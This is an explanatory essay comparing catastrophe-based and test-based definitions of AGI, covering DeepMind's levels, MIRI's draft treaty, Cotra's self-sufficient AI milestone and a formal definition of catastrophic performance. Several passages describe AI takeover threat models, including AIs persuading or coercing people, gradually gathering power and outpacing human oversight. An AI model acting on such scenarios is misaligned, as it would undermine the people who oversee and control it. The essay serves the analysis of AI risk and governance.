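# Should AGI be defined by the catastrophe it could cause or by a capability that can be checked beforehand?

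## What is in dispute when people define AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability, at roughly the human level or above. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek, have said they intend to build it, according to *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. But nobody has settled what would count as success. Some people define AGI by what a machine can do, and others by its effect on the economy. Some of those who fear the technology most define it by the power to kill or overthrow humanity.

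### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which warned that fully automated arms production would make any standoff between equal powers unstable, since each side would feel pressed to start building up first. His definition, which METR reproduces, covers systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Although the paper warned of catastrophe, Gubrud defined the term by what the machines could do and argued for the danger separately.

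Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad, human-level abilities. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. He had reservations about the new name from the start. He points out that no real system is ever wholly general, and says of intelligence that "nobody has a totally clear idea what it means".

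The term "AGI" caught on because some AI researchers were unhappy with the direction of their field. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes researchers who thought the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to its original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everybody else's work.

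### Definitions that differ in kind

The best-known definition today, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, measures AGI by paid work: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has since put less weight on the term. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes his latest statement of principles as more concerned with the present than with a future AGI, although OpenAI's *our principles* still mentions working with "other AGI efforts".

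*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by how well they perform compared with people and by whether they do so on one task or many. The grades run from "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) through "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". The ChatGPT of that time counted as Emerging. The grades are not a complete test because, as Scientific American notes, the paper leaves out which tasks to use, how many of them would make a system general, and how to fix the human standard. Morris calls the choice of tasks an open area of research.

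Goertzel's early definition, quoted in the newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)*, requires an AGI to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" as well as the ability to solve new problems. Two machines with identical scores could differ in self-understanding and self-control, because these concern what goes on inside the machines. Other people define AGI only by its economic results. METR lists $100 billion in profits and 10% annual growth in world output among the proposed marks of AGI.

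These definitions fall into groups according to what they look at, with catastrophe as one further possibility.

| What the definition looks at | An example | What someone would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inner workings | A system that understands and controls itself | How the system produces its behaviour |
| Performance on tests | Google DeepMind's levels | How it does on chosen tasks, compared with people |
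| Economic effects | World output growing 10% a year | What happened to profits, output or jobs |
| Catastrophe | A system that overthrows humanity, or could | Whether the disaster happened, or would happen if the system tried |

Definitions based on capability and definitions based on economic results can overlap. OpenAI's definition uses an economic standard, but a system could meet it by being better at the work than people, before any firm had used it. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a "Modern Turing Test" in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 over several months, so passing the test is itself an economic result.

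Much of the variety in definitions of AGI is among those that describe it as human-like performance across many tasks. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, including AGI. About twenty of the 101 define AGI this way. The most demanding require a system that can solve almost every task a human can, while the least demanding require one that handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily. A machine could meet the easier standard years before the harder one.

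The Institute sorts its collection differently from the table, by the form of the system, the technical path to it, its effects on society, and the "critical capabilities" that could do extreme harm. The last group is closest to a catastrophe-based definition, which counts a system as AGI because of the disaster it causes or could cause. The group includes terms such as "rogue AI" and "runaway AI", but the Institute lists these separately from AGI, while a catastrophe-based definition goes further and reserves the word AGI for the dangerous system.

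### Events, abilities and proxies

"The AI killed people" reports an event. "It could kill people" is a claim about an ability, which the AI may have even if nobody ever sees it used. "It scored 90% on a virology test" gives a proxy, something people measure in place of what they care about.

A chemist can call a bottle of cyanide solution lethal before anyone has drunk from it. The chemist is claiming that the solution is able to kill an adult who swallows it, and the evidence is a proxy, the concentration measured by an instrument. People can tell from that reading that the solution is lethal only because toxicologists have studied the dose in other ways, through animal experiments, records of past poisonings and knowledge of what cyanide does to cells.

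A catastrophe-based definition can take either of the first two forms. On the event version, a system counts as AGI only once it has caused the disaster, so nobody could use the definition as a warning. On the ability version, a system counts as AGI if it could cause the disaster despite human resistance. This is much closer to how people talk about poisons, which they identify by the harm a substance can do, and it makes the catastrophe view far more reasonable than it first sounds. But toxicologists can learn from past poisonings, while no machine has ever overthrown humanity, so AI researchers have no comparable cases against which to calibrate their tests.

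The alternative to both versions is a checkable definition, whose conditions people can test before any disaster, with a result that competent people would accept. The event version can never be checked this way, but the ability version might be if researchers had good enough proxies for the ability. The two camps are therefore not exact opposites, and someone could want a definition that is both catastrophe-based and checkable.

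The distinction between an event and an ability also matters for the economic definitions. METR describes the profit standard as "generating" $100 billion. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, which relies on a report in The Information, the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft referred to systems that *can* reach that sum. A system might have that ability years before it earns the money.

A proxy typically fails when something satisfies it without having the property it is meant to indicate. Mitchell gives the example of standardised exams. Passing the bar exam is decent evidence that a person can do other things lawyers do, because these skills tend to occur together in people. A language model may pass because its training data contained similar questions, so its score is much weaker evidence. Lawmakers have had the same problem. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s was meant to keep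 weapons of mass destruction out of space, and it banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space on a path that did not strictly count as an orbit. The Institute for Law & AI uses the case to show what happens when a legal term does not match its purpose.

### Which definition is best depends on the job

Facts do little to settle arguments about what counts as AGI, as a half-fictional dialogue posted on a web forum in 2022 shows. One speaker claims that PaLM, a Google language model of that year, has achieved general intelligence. The other, a professor, replies that PaLM is as far from it as a rock is from a baby. The first speaker then asks what test would change the professor's mind, and the professor proposes that an AGI should be able to replace more than half of all human jobs. The first speaker objects that no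 human could do that, so a superintelligence would pass the test but a machine only as capable as a person would fail it, and the two end without agreeing.

Readers then argued about the test itself. One was confident they could do more than half of human jobs, given about three weeks of training and fluency in every language. Another replied that it depended on whether "half of all jobs" meant the jobs held by half of all workers or half the occupations on an official list.

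The dialogue's writer had also met people who said that AGI would never exist, and others who said that Gato, a DeepMind system that could do many unrelated tasks, already was one. The writer remarked that both groups might make exactly the same predictions about the next few years. People who disagree in this way can examine the same machine without getting any closer to agreement, as the argument over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed again in September 2026. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a 2025 Scientific American article, complains that the target for machine intelligence has kept moving. That is a real problem for measuring progress, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know what the machine can do.

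For this reason the Institute for Law & AI asks what a definition is for instead of looking for the one correct definition. It distinguishes three purposes. Engineers and scientists who want to build advanced AI need a shared goal and some idea of the steps towards it. Scholars who study its effects need terms that also cover the people and institutions around the machine. Regulators need a way to say which systems a rule covers. The list could also include forecasters, who need an outcome that a judge can declare to have happened or not by a given date, and the public, who need a word they can understand without a technical explanation.

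A definition that suits one purpose may not suit another. One based on "self-understanding" might guide research for decades but be of no use to an inspector. An accountant could quickly apply a profit threshold, but a scientist would learn little about the machine from it, and a system might reach it too late for a regulator concerned with safety.

The standards for a definition are most explicit in regulation. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett says a legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The Institute mentions a further requirement, "ex ante clarity", which means that people can tell whether a model falls under the definition, ideally before it is released or even developed. This is close to the demand for a checkable definition, but it comes from lawyers' ordinary needs rather than from a particular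 view of catastrophe. In many countries, courts also read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what the experts had in mind.

The Institute considers the word AGI a weak basis for legal duties, because public safety depends on a system's effects and dangerous abilities, which a system could have without being general. But it thinks the word is valuable in public debate, even for people who doubt that anyone will build AGI soon, because leading companies say AGI is their goal and citizens can ask whether they want it pursued.

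Knowing what a definition is for does not settle every disagreement. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence, like health, is both a descriptive and an evaluative concept, so any definition of it includes a judgement about what is worth having. A definition based on paid work, for example, ranks paid work above other kinds. Google DeepMind's levels leave out physical tasks, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find puzzling because physical tasks are no harder to test. One old proposal is that the machine should walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. On this view, a catastrophe-based definition is no more value-laden than its rivals, and it is open about ranking survival first. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists in machines or in people and considers AGI little more than a marketing slogan.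 Others would drop the term.

People who keep using the term AGI disagree about what it should mean. One side wants it to mean a system that causes or could cause a catastrophe for humanity, because that is the outcome they most need a word to warn about. The other side wants it to mean a capability that people can test for and agree on before any harm occurs. The two sides also disagree about whether tests can give warning in time and how each definition would affect forecasts, laws and contracts.

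## The case for defining AGI by the catastrophe it could cause

No prominent author appears to argue outright that a system becomes AGI only once it has caused a catastrophe. The closest example is a forecasting prize whose rules counted extinction as AGI. Few of the people who fear AI most would wait for a disaster before calling a system AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers who expect AI to kill everyone, speaks of a "dangerous level" of intelligence, which a system could reach without having hurt anybody.

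The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has defined superintelligence both by its capabilities and by the catastrophe it could cause. Its essay *The Problem* defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones, and argues separately that such AI would be catastrophic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's proposal for postponing the technology, similarly describes AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". *Article II* of MIRI's draft treaty instead covers any AI whose cognitive performance is so far above the human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

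The word "could" makes this definition about what an AI is able to do, and a ban could hardly work otherwise. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by MIRI's technical governance team, presents the treaty as a preliminary sketch. The team does not claim to know when AI will reach this point, and MIRI's *Article I* gives that uncertainty as the reason for also banning work that materially advances towards superintelligence.

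### What such a system would have to be able to do

The simplest version comes from an online debate, in which one writer proposed that any software able to drive humanity extinct, even while people tried to prevent it, should count as AGI. The writer was answering someone who reserved the term for machines that reason in the right way internally, and who thought language models might be able to kill everyone without qualifying. Without the condition about prevention, the definition would include a program that could kill people only if nobody tried to switch it off.

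The writer called this condition sufficient for AGI but not necessary. An ordinary person could not destroy humanity, and neither could a machine with the same breadth of ability. The writer also gave about a 30% chance that AGI had arrived three years earlier, when no AI could have killed everyone. So the condition can identify some systems as AGI, but not the point at which AGI begins.

Other people would set a lower bar than extinction, which is the ability to take control. "Takeover-capable AI" means AI that could take control from humanity if it tried. Someone who favoured the term in another online discussion argued that such an AI would not need to belong to a higher order of intelligence. Some conquerors have seized large parts of the world even though they were cleverer than those around them only in limited ways. An AI might do much the same by repeatedly persuading people that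 they would be better off following its advice.

That discussion began with a different proposal, "overwhelming superintelligence". The writer wanted to distinguish an AI smarter than any one person from an AI smarter than humanity as a whole. The writer thought people could build the first kind without everyone dying, but that an AI smarter than all of humanity could outmanoeuvre everybody at once and would push any small mismatch between its aims and human aims to an extreme. The writer also worried about large numbers of moderately superhuman systems, each harmless alone, gradually steering more power towards themselves.

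Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI could take over the world, chose a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in early 2026. AI systems would meet this definition if they, together with their chips, robots and power plants, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

With hardware like today's, the AIs would need robots to maintain the power supply and repair the buildings. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centres. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps prepare for geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks they would eventually need science well beyond anything humans have discovered.

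She argues that AIs would need to become self-sufficient before they killed everyone, because if they still relied on human engineers to run the power grid, they would soon shut down too. People could watch for this, since an AI attempting a takeover would probably try to become less dependent on humans.

The connection has gaps, some of which Cotra points out herself. An AI might manipulate or coerce people into building what it needed, perhaps in secret. It might also rule the world indefinitely while human workers did the physical jobs. Her argument also depends on the AI acting to keep itself running. A participant in the debate about extinction-capable software observed that killing everyone is much easier than killing everyone and then carrying on without them. An AI that miscalculated, or had no aim that required its own survival, could cause extinction without being self-sufficient.

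Cotra considered forecasting an AI takeover directly but found it too unclear what would count as one. She also distrusts what she calls "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all". Two people may agree that AI will soon match humans at virtually all cognitive tasks while one imagines a better office assistant and the other imagines robots that run mines and chip factories. Asking them whether the machines could survive a plague that killed every human would quickly reveal the disagreement.

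She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. If a plague killed all humans in the first quarter of 2036, she thinks the AIs could probably keep living and growing for centuries. These are personal judgements, and she expects many people who say AGI is already here to find them absurd. She thinks a milestone should bring out disagreements that large.

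Cotra credits Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, with a similar idea. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* reports that Buterin would count an AI as AGI if it could carry on civilisation by itself, given a robot body, after all humans had vanished. He admits that this is very hard to measure, but thinks it captures the difference people sense between a tool that always needs human input and something that can sustain itself. He reserves "superintelligence" for the stage at which human help no longer adds anything to the AI's work, as has already happened in board games.

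Buterin's thought experiment gives the AI a robot body, while Cotra counts only the robots and factories that exist. An AI with every necessary skill would fail her test if people still built and repaired the power stations. She regards this as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and she doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects decades of delay has a real disagreement with her about the future, and comparing their forecasts of self-sufficiency would reveal it.

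In both of these thought experiments, something other than the AIs kills the humans, and the test is whether the AIs can manage afterwards. Much of the support for the catastrophe view is support for giving dangerous AI its own name rather than for redefining AGI. Buterin and the writer who proposed the extinction condition use the term "AGI", but Cotra tries to avoid it, and the people who suggested the other two terms were looking for a replacement for "superintelligence".

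### Reasons for the view

Many people follow AI closely only because it might change the future drastically, and a definition by catastrophe is based on what they care about. The writer who proposed the extinction condition cared about whether AI would drive humanity extinct and whether the AI would then die out as well. How the system worked inside mattered to this writer only if it affected those outcomes. The debate included a passage of fiction in which an AI merely "fake-plans" and "fake-learns" but causes real deaths. The writer took this as mockery of people who would refuse to call a lethal machine AGI because of how it works inside.

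The opponent in that debate agreed that anything able to change the future drastically deserves attention, but thought it silly to call all such things AGI when people could simply say that a system is dangerous but not AGI. This is a good reply, because people need a word for a danger this important but have little reason to use one that already means something else.

A more practical argument concerns marketing. Cotra notes that "AGI" is easy to water down and gives the example of Dean Ball, a commentator who suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically qualified. She replied that the model still could not do some useful things people do, such as running a profitable vending machine. People have begun to water down "superintelligence" too. Some once reserved the word for AI that could outthink all of humanity, and it now sometimes describes systems that excel at certain coding problems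 but lose track of longer projects.

Under a catastrophe-based definition, most companies would hesitate to call a product AGI, because they would be telling customers and regulators that it could overpower humanity. This would not prevent all misuse of the term, since a company can also advertise danger as a sign of power. The writer who proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" tried to discourage misuse by choosing a name too clumsy for anyone to want to use in casual conversation. Another participant objected that researchers should not give up a good word each time people on social media misuse it.

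The definition also leaves open how the machine works. The writer who proposed the extinction condition doubted that there is one correct way to think, and expected many kinds of algorithm with different strengths. If that is right, a definition tied to one design could miss a dangerous system built differently. A definition by consequences covers both a single program and a million cooperating copies, so people don't have to settle the difficult question of where one AI ends and another begins.

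Perhaps the best reason to define AGI by the catastrophe it could cause is that an AI's abilities can be uneven. An AI might be brilliant at virology and persuasion but worse than a toddler at some household task. It would fail any standard that required human-level ability in every area, though that weakness might not make people any safer. Even the person who denied that language models were AGI accepted that a system might be able to destroy humanity without being able to innovate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also reject the idea that AI must surpass people in every field before it becomes hard to control. A narrow skill can matter a great deal if the system has access to a critical decision or a powerful tool.

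### Things that qualify but should not

The writer first said that people talk about AGI because it could drastically change the future of the universe. The opponent objected that this fails as a definition, since a large enough antimatter bomb or a supervirus could also drastically change the future and neither is AGI. The writer then proposed the extinction condition, which excludes both because it covers only software that runs on computers.

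A harder example for the extinction condition was the flight-control program for a rocket that redirects asteroids. Someone could program it to find a large asteroid and steer it into the Earth. The program could then cause extinction without having general intelligence. The writer who had proposed the condition conceded the point.

Requiring that the program cause extinction despite resistance rules out a simple guidance program only if people can stop it. If the program only follows a fixed course, people might destroy the rocket or push the asteroid aside. But if they had too little warning or no other rocket ready, they would fail, and the program would count as AGI.

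MIRI's draft treaty avoids the problem by adding requirements. The system must be artificial intelligence, defined as computation that performs tasks requiring such things as cognition, planning and learning, and it must be able to destroy humanity through superhuman cognitive performance. This excludes the asteroid program, because the people who wrote it did the planning. But the definition now relies on a judgement about cognitive ability, which defining AGI by catastrophe was supposed to make unnecessary. The other formulations exclude the program more simply, since it could neither govern people nor run a chip factory.

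### Whether danger becomes true by definition

If AGI means AI that could destroy humanity, then "AGI could destroy humanity" is true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", and nobody could discover or refute it. People who spent years arguing that AGI would be dangerous would have won the argument by redefining the term.

Defenders can answer that the factual questions remain in another form. "Poison is harmful" is true by definition, but finding out whether a particular bottle contains poison takes chemistry. People would still have to find out whether anyone can build an AI that could destroy humanity, whether current methods lead to one, and how soon. Under the ability version, they would also have to ask whether such an AI would use its power, since it might not. The event version leaves fewer questions open, because every AGI has by definition already done the damage.

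The answer works only if people keep to one meaning of "AGI". Suppose someone argues that AGI can destroy humanity by definition, that several companies are trying to build AGI, and that those companies are therefore trying to build something that can destroy humanity. The conclusion does not follow if the companies use "AGI" to mean software that does most paid work. It might still be true, but showing that would require evidence about what such software could do.

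*The Problem*, by MIRI, avoids circularity by defining superintelligence in terms of its abilities and then arguing that it would be deadly, a claim that could turn out to be false. The writer who proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" likewise defined the term by how far an AI outthinks humanity, and separately predicted that everyone would probably die unless its builders gave it aims within a narrow range. This approach is better for persuading sceptics, while a definition based on lethality suits a treaty, whose drafters have already decided what they want to prevent.

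### Whether the world's defences should count

Whether an AI could overwhelm people depends partly on the precautions they take. A commenter raised this objection to the term "overwhelming superintelligence", arguing that an AI smarter than any individual human, but not smarter than all of humanity, might take over if precautions were poor and might fail if they were good. The commenter therefore thought it odd to use "overwhelmingly" as though it described only the AI's intelligence.

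Defining AGI by the catastrophe it could cause has strange results, because whether a model qualifies depends partly on its surroundings. If a government closed its disease-surveillance programme, a model sitting unchanged on a laboratory's server might become AGI because an engineered epidemic would now succeed, and it would stop being AGI if the programme reopened. The tools and services available to the AI matter too. In the same discussion, someone imagined an AI with only nineteenth-century technology that would have to mine coal and build a steam engine to power its computer, whereas one connected to the modern internet could earn money and order circuit boards by post.

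The writer who proposed the term thought it was useful for the definition to depend on civilisation's resilience as well as the AI's power. People can avoid being overwhelmed by not building AI above a certain power, or by making civilisation harder to overwhelm. If the definition takes account of both, people are less likely to overlook the second option.

The commenter answered that the two situations call for different precautions. At some level of ability, people probably could not control an AI whatever they did. Below that level, some AIs could take over only if people were careless, and others could not take over themselves but could build a successor that would. If one word covers them all, people may give up trying to control systems they still could, or trust a safeguard that has no chance of working. The writer largely accepted the distinctions and explained that "overwhelming"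 had meant an AI so clever that humanity would have to change just as radically to cope with it.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the relationship as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control(t) is people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. The gap can widen because AI improves or because oversight gets worse. Nobody has a common scale for the two terms, so the formula only helps to organise the question. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that a widening gap does not in itself show that control is inadequate.

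A definition could solve part of the problem by stating its conditions, as toxicologists do when they give a lethal dose for an untreated adult. It might define AGI as an AI that could take over against the defences of a particular year, with a stated amount of computing power and internet access. Closing a health programme would then not change whether an AI counts as AGI. But the definition would gradually become a less accurate guide to the actual danger as defences changed.

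### Powerful systems that do no harm

Suppose two AIs are equally able to destroy humanity, but only one does. Under the event version, only that one is AGI, even though no test of their abilities could have told them apart beforehand. The event version can also be too broad. If a terrorist used a limited AI program to help cause a catastrophe, the program might count as AGI because people had died, even though it could have done very little by itself.

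The ability version counts both of the equally powerful AIs. This makes sense for anyone deciding on precautions, because developers may not know what a system would do with its power. It also allows for the hope that some very powerful AI will be safe. However, "takeover-capable" sounds like an accusation. Partly for this reason, a participant in the discussion preferred "independence-gaining AGI", since people can call such an AGI aligned without seeming to contradict themselves.

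Even a well-behaved AI could be dangerous. Another participant imagined an AI that was capable of takeover but obeyed one company executive perfectly, and wondered whether that would be worse than an AI nobody controlled.

The formulations give different results for these cases.

| Definition | Asteroid-steering program | AI that rules the world but needs human workers | AI that could destroy humanity but never does |
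|---|---|---|---|
| Software that could cause extinction despite resistance | Yes, if people could not stop it | Only if it could also kill everyone | Yes |
| Takeover-capable AI | No | Yes | Yes, if it could also take control |
| Overwhelming superintelligence | No | Only if it outthinks humanity as a whole | Only if it outthinks humanity as a whole |
| Self-sufficient AI | No | No | Only if it could run without people |
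| Event version, with extinction as the event | Only after the impact, if it counts as AI | No | No |

### Why the event version tells people nothing

If an AI becomes AGI only by killing every human, no human could ever truthfully announce that AGI had arrived. The sentence "there is no AGI yet" was true in 1950 and would still be true one minute before the last people died.

A statement that would be true whether or not a disaster is coming cannot help anyone judge the danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everybody next year. The statement "there is no AGI yet" is certain to be true today whether or not that will happen. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, hearing it should therefore leave the person's estimate at 5%.

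On the ability version, the same sentence would mean that no existing AI could cause extinction. It would become false as soon as someone built an AI that could, perhaps years before anybody was hurt. Establishing that it was still true would be difficult, but it would give people good reason to feel safer, which establishing the event version would not.

A definition based on a catastrophe that leaves survivors is slightly better than one based on extinction. If AGI meant an AI that had killed a billion people, the survivors could report that it existed and might use that knowledge to prevent a second disaster, but the definition would have given no warning to the people who died.

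### Which catastrophe

Both versions are incomplete until someone says what the catastrophe is. Sienicki and Sienicki treat existential catastrophe, the permanent ruin of humanity's future, as a family of outcomes and define three:

- Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
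- Permanent disempowerment means that people have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back, even if they are numerous and prosperous.

None of these outcomes automatically leads to another. People live all over the world, and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure, so an AI could wreck the world economy and still be unable to kill everyone. To show that it could cause extinction, someone would have to explain why every attempt to stop it would fail and why no group of survivors could adapt. A system that caused the worst disaster in history might still not meet a definition that requires the ability to cause extinction.

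The probability also depends on which catastrophe is meant. Sienicki and Sienicki write the chance of an existential outcome by way of a civilisation-scale catastrophe as p_cat × (1 − Q_cat), where p_cat is the chance of the catastrophe and Q_cat is the chance that humanity then avoids all three outcomes. With invented figures of 10% for p_cat and 95% for Q_cat, the result is 0.5%, so the catastrophe is twenty times as likely as an existential outcome reached through it. The total chance of an existential outcome must also include gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one decision after another, without any sudden disaster, until they can no longer take them back.

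Collapse and disempowerment would leave people alive, but the survivors could say that things were very bad without being able to show that AGI, as the event version defines it, had arrived. Both outcomes require the loss to be permanent, and a society that has not recovered after a hundred years may still recover in the next hundred. People who have handed most decisions to machines may keep their parliaments and elections, and disagree about whether they still have any real influence.

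In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) judge an AI by the results its designer should expect, so they don't have to wait for the outcome. They begin with baseline value, V^∅, the expected value of the future if nobody deploys the AI. An AI that does worse than this is harmful, but the harm can be trivial, as when a robot knocks over a vase. They therefore add orthogonal value, V^⊥, the expected value of a future that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, that future is a random course of events that is independent of human preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program.

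Marklund and colleagues illustrate orthogonal value with the game Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city, and a computer then fills every cell of the world with a random block. The city would disappear, and almost certainly nothing the player wanted would replace it. This would be very bad for the player, but a malicious opponent could do worse by building something the player hated, such as a city of giant spiders. Marklund and colleagues chose orthogonal value, the milder standard, because the usual fear about AI is that it will destroy what people value as a by-product of some other aim, as loggers harm animals when they clear a forest.

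An AI's expected performance V is "η-catastrophic" if

V ≤ ηV^⊥ + (1 − η)V^∅,

where η runs from 0 to 1 and gives the degree of catastrophe. At η = 0 the AI does no better than leaving things alone. At η = 1 it can be expected to undo everything that separates the world people have from one unrelated to their wishes. In a small example on a 48-by-48 grid, Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0. An AI with an expected value of 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree 0.5.

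This definition fits neither the event version nor the ability version. An AI that could destroy humanity but could be relied on not to would not be catastrophic, while a reckless one would be, even if everyone happened to survive. The definition can apply before any harm occurs, but only if the designer can put probabilities on what the AI will do and numbers on what people want. Because it measures results rather than intelligence, a very simple program controlling a dangerous enough machine could qualify. This would be a poor definition of AGI, but Marklund and colleagues do not offer it as one.

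Because the definition uses expected value, it can also miss the risk that worries people who fear extinction. Suppose the baseline is worth 100 and the orthogonal future 0. An AI has a 10% chance of producing the orthogonal future and a 90% chance of producing one worth 120. Its expected value is 108, which is above the baseline, so under this definition it is not catastrophic to any degree. Someone who finds a 10% chance of losing everything unacceptable would need either a definition that treats the worst outcomes separately or a scale of value on which losing everything is much worse.

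## The case for defining AGI by tests that can be run in advance

Researchers can't safely run a direct test of whether an AI could destroy humanity. People who want a checkable definition therefore prefer to define AGI by abilities that researchers can measure safely, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar game or remembering yesterday's conversation. They may still think AGI is dangerous, but they want people to be able to agree on whether it exists before arguing about what it will do.

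### What people gain from a shared test

If AGI means a system that does as well as an educated adult on an agreed set of tasks, someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to kill everyone can watch the same test and accept the same result without changing their minds about the future. They will probably disagree about whether a new model is AGI if the term means a system that could overthrow humanity, because the answer depends on how well governments would respond, how quickly the AI could get what it needed, and other questions that already divide them.

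An agreed test also makes it possible to show that a claim about AGI is wrong. When a company announces that it has built AGI, anyone can ask to see the system do the tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, point out that showing that a system has not reached a given level is fairly simple. Testers only have to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot. Sceptics who say that language models will never amount to AGI likewise have to name tasks the models will fail, and a later model may succeed at those tasks.

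Most importantly, people can test a system while it is still in the laboratory. Morris and colleagues would call a system AGI as soon as it had demonstrated the necessary abilities, whether or not anyone had put it to use. They reject definitions that depend on how many workers a system has replaced, because legal, social or safety concerns might keep a capable system off the market. A government that used their approach could act before the system had affected anybody outside the company.

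Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus and the lawyers who have to apply the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also need a plain yes or no on whether AGI has been achieved.

### What makes a definition checkable

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) proposes a framework, DAF-AGI, for judging whether a definition is fit to settle public claims about AGI. Its basic criterion is whether competent parties would agree on the outcome of the test. They can agree only if the definition makes clear what would count as failure. An experiment can refute the claim that a particular system meets a definition, but not the definition itself, which only specifies how people will use a word.

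Aguilera Briones adds four more criteria:

- **Generality.** The definition fixes a broad range of domains before anyone sees how the system performs, or requires the system to cope with conditions nobody prepared it for.
- **Autonomy.** The definition states whether the system must set its own goals or whether responding to prompts is enough. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- **Comparison.** "Better than a human" means little until someone says which human, and at what.
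- **Stability.** The same rule gives comparable results over time, and nobody can change it retrospectively once the results are in.

Each definition gets a rating of low, partial or high on each criterion, with no overall total. A separate audit then records who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change the rules. A company that writes the definition, runs the test and announces a pass may be correct, but others have reason to want an independent check.

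Aguilera Briones tested the framework on the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition that let the speaker choose the tasks, and failed under one that required the system to match the adult's whole range of abilities. People who argue about such claims may therefore agree about every test result but mean different things by "well-educated adult".

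The framework's main criterion is agreement between competent people, yet Aguilera Briones chose and rated the definitions alone, and leaves it to later work to find out whether other raters would give the same marks. The criteria are also suited specifically to reaching a public verdict. Aguilera Briones accepts that someone who wants to trigger precautions early can reasonably tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in a verdict. None of the five criteria concerns timing. A definition that required a billion deaths might have a very clear test, so anyone who wants a warning must also require a test that can be run beforehand.

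### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues define each grade above "Emerging" by how a system compares with skilled adults. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Counting only skilled adults makes the standard stricter. A test of English writing, for example, compares the system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

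A narrow system does one task or a clearly defined set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Its level is the one it reaches or exceeds on most of these tasks, so excelling at a few cannot make up for weakness at the rest. The chess program Stockfish is Superhuman but narrow. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they counted as Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI, which nobody had achieved, was closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

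Models have improved enormously since then. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) uses "AGI" to mean the Competent level and describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". This description is a judgement rather than a test result, because Morris and colleagues left the tasks to be chosen later. They expected a system would have to pass a very high share of the tasks, but probably not all, since people have gaps in their abilities too. They also wanted a "living benchmark" that testers could keep adding tasks to. This would make the test harder to game, but a system that passed one version might fail a later one without having changed. Aguilera Briones accordingly rates the levels high for generality and for clarity about autonomy, but only partial on the other three criteria.

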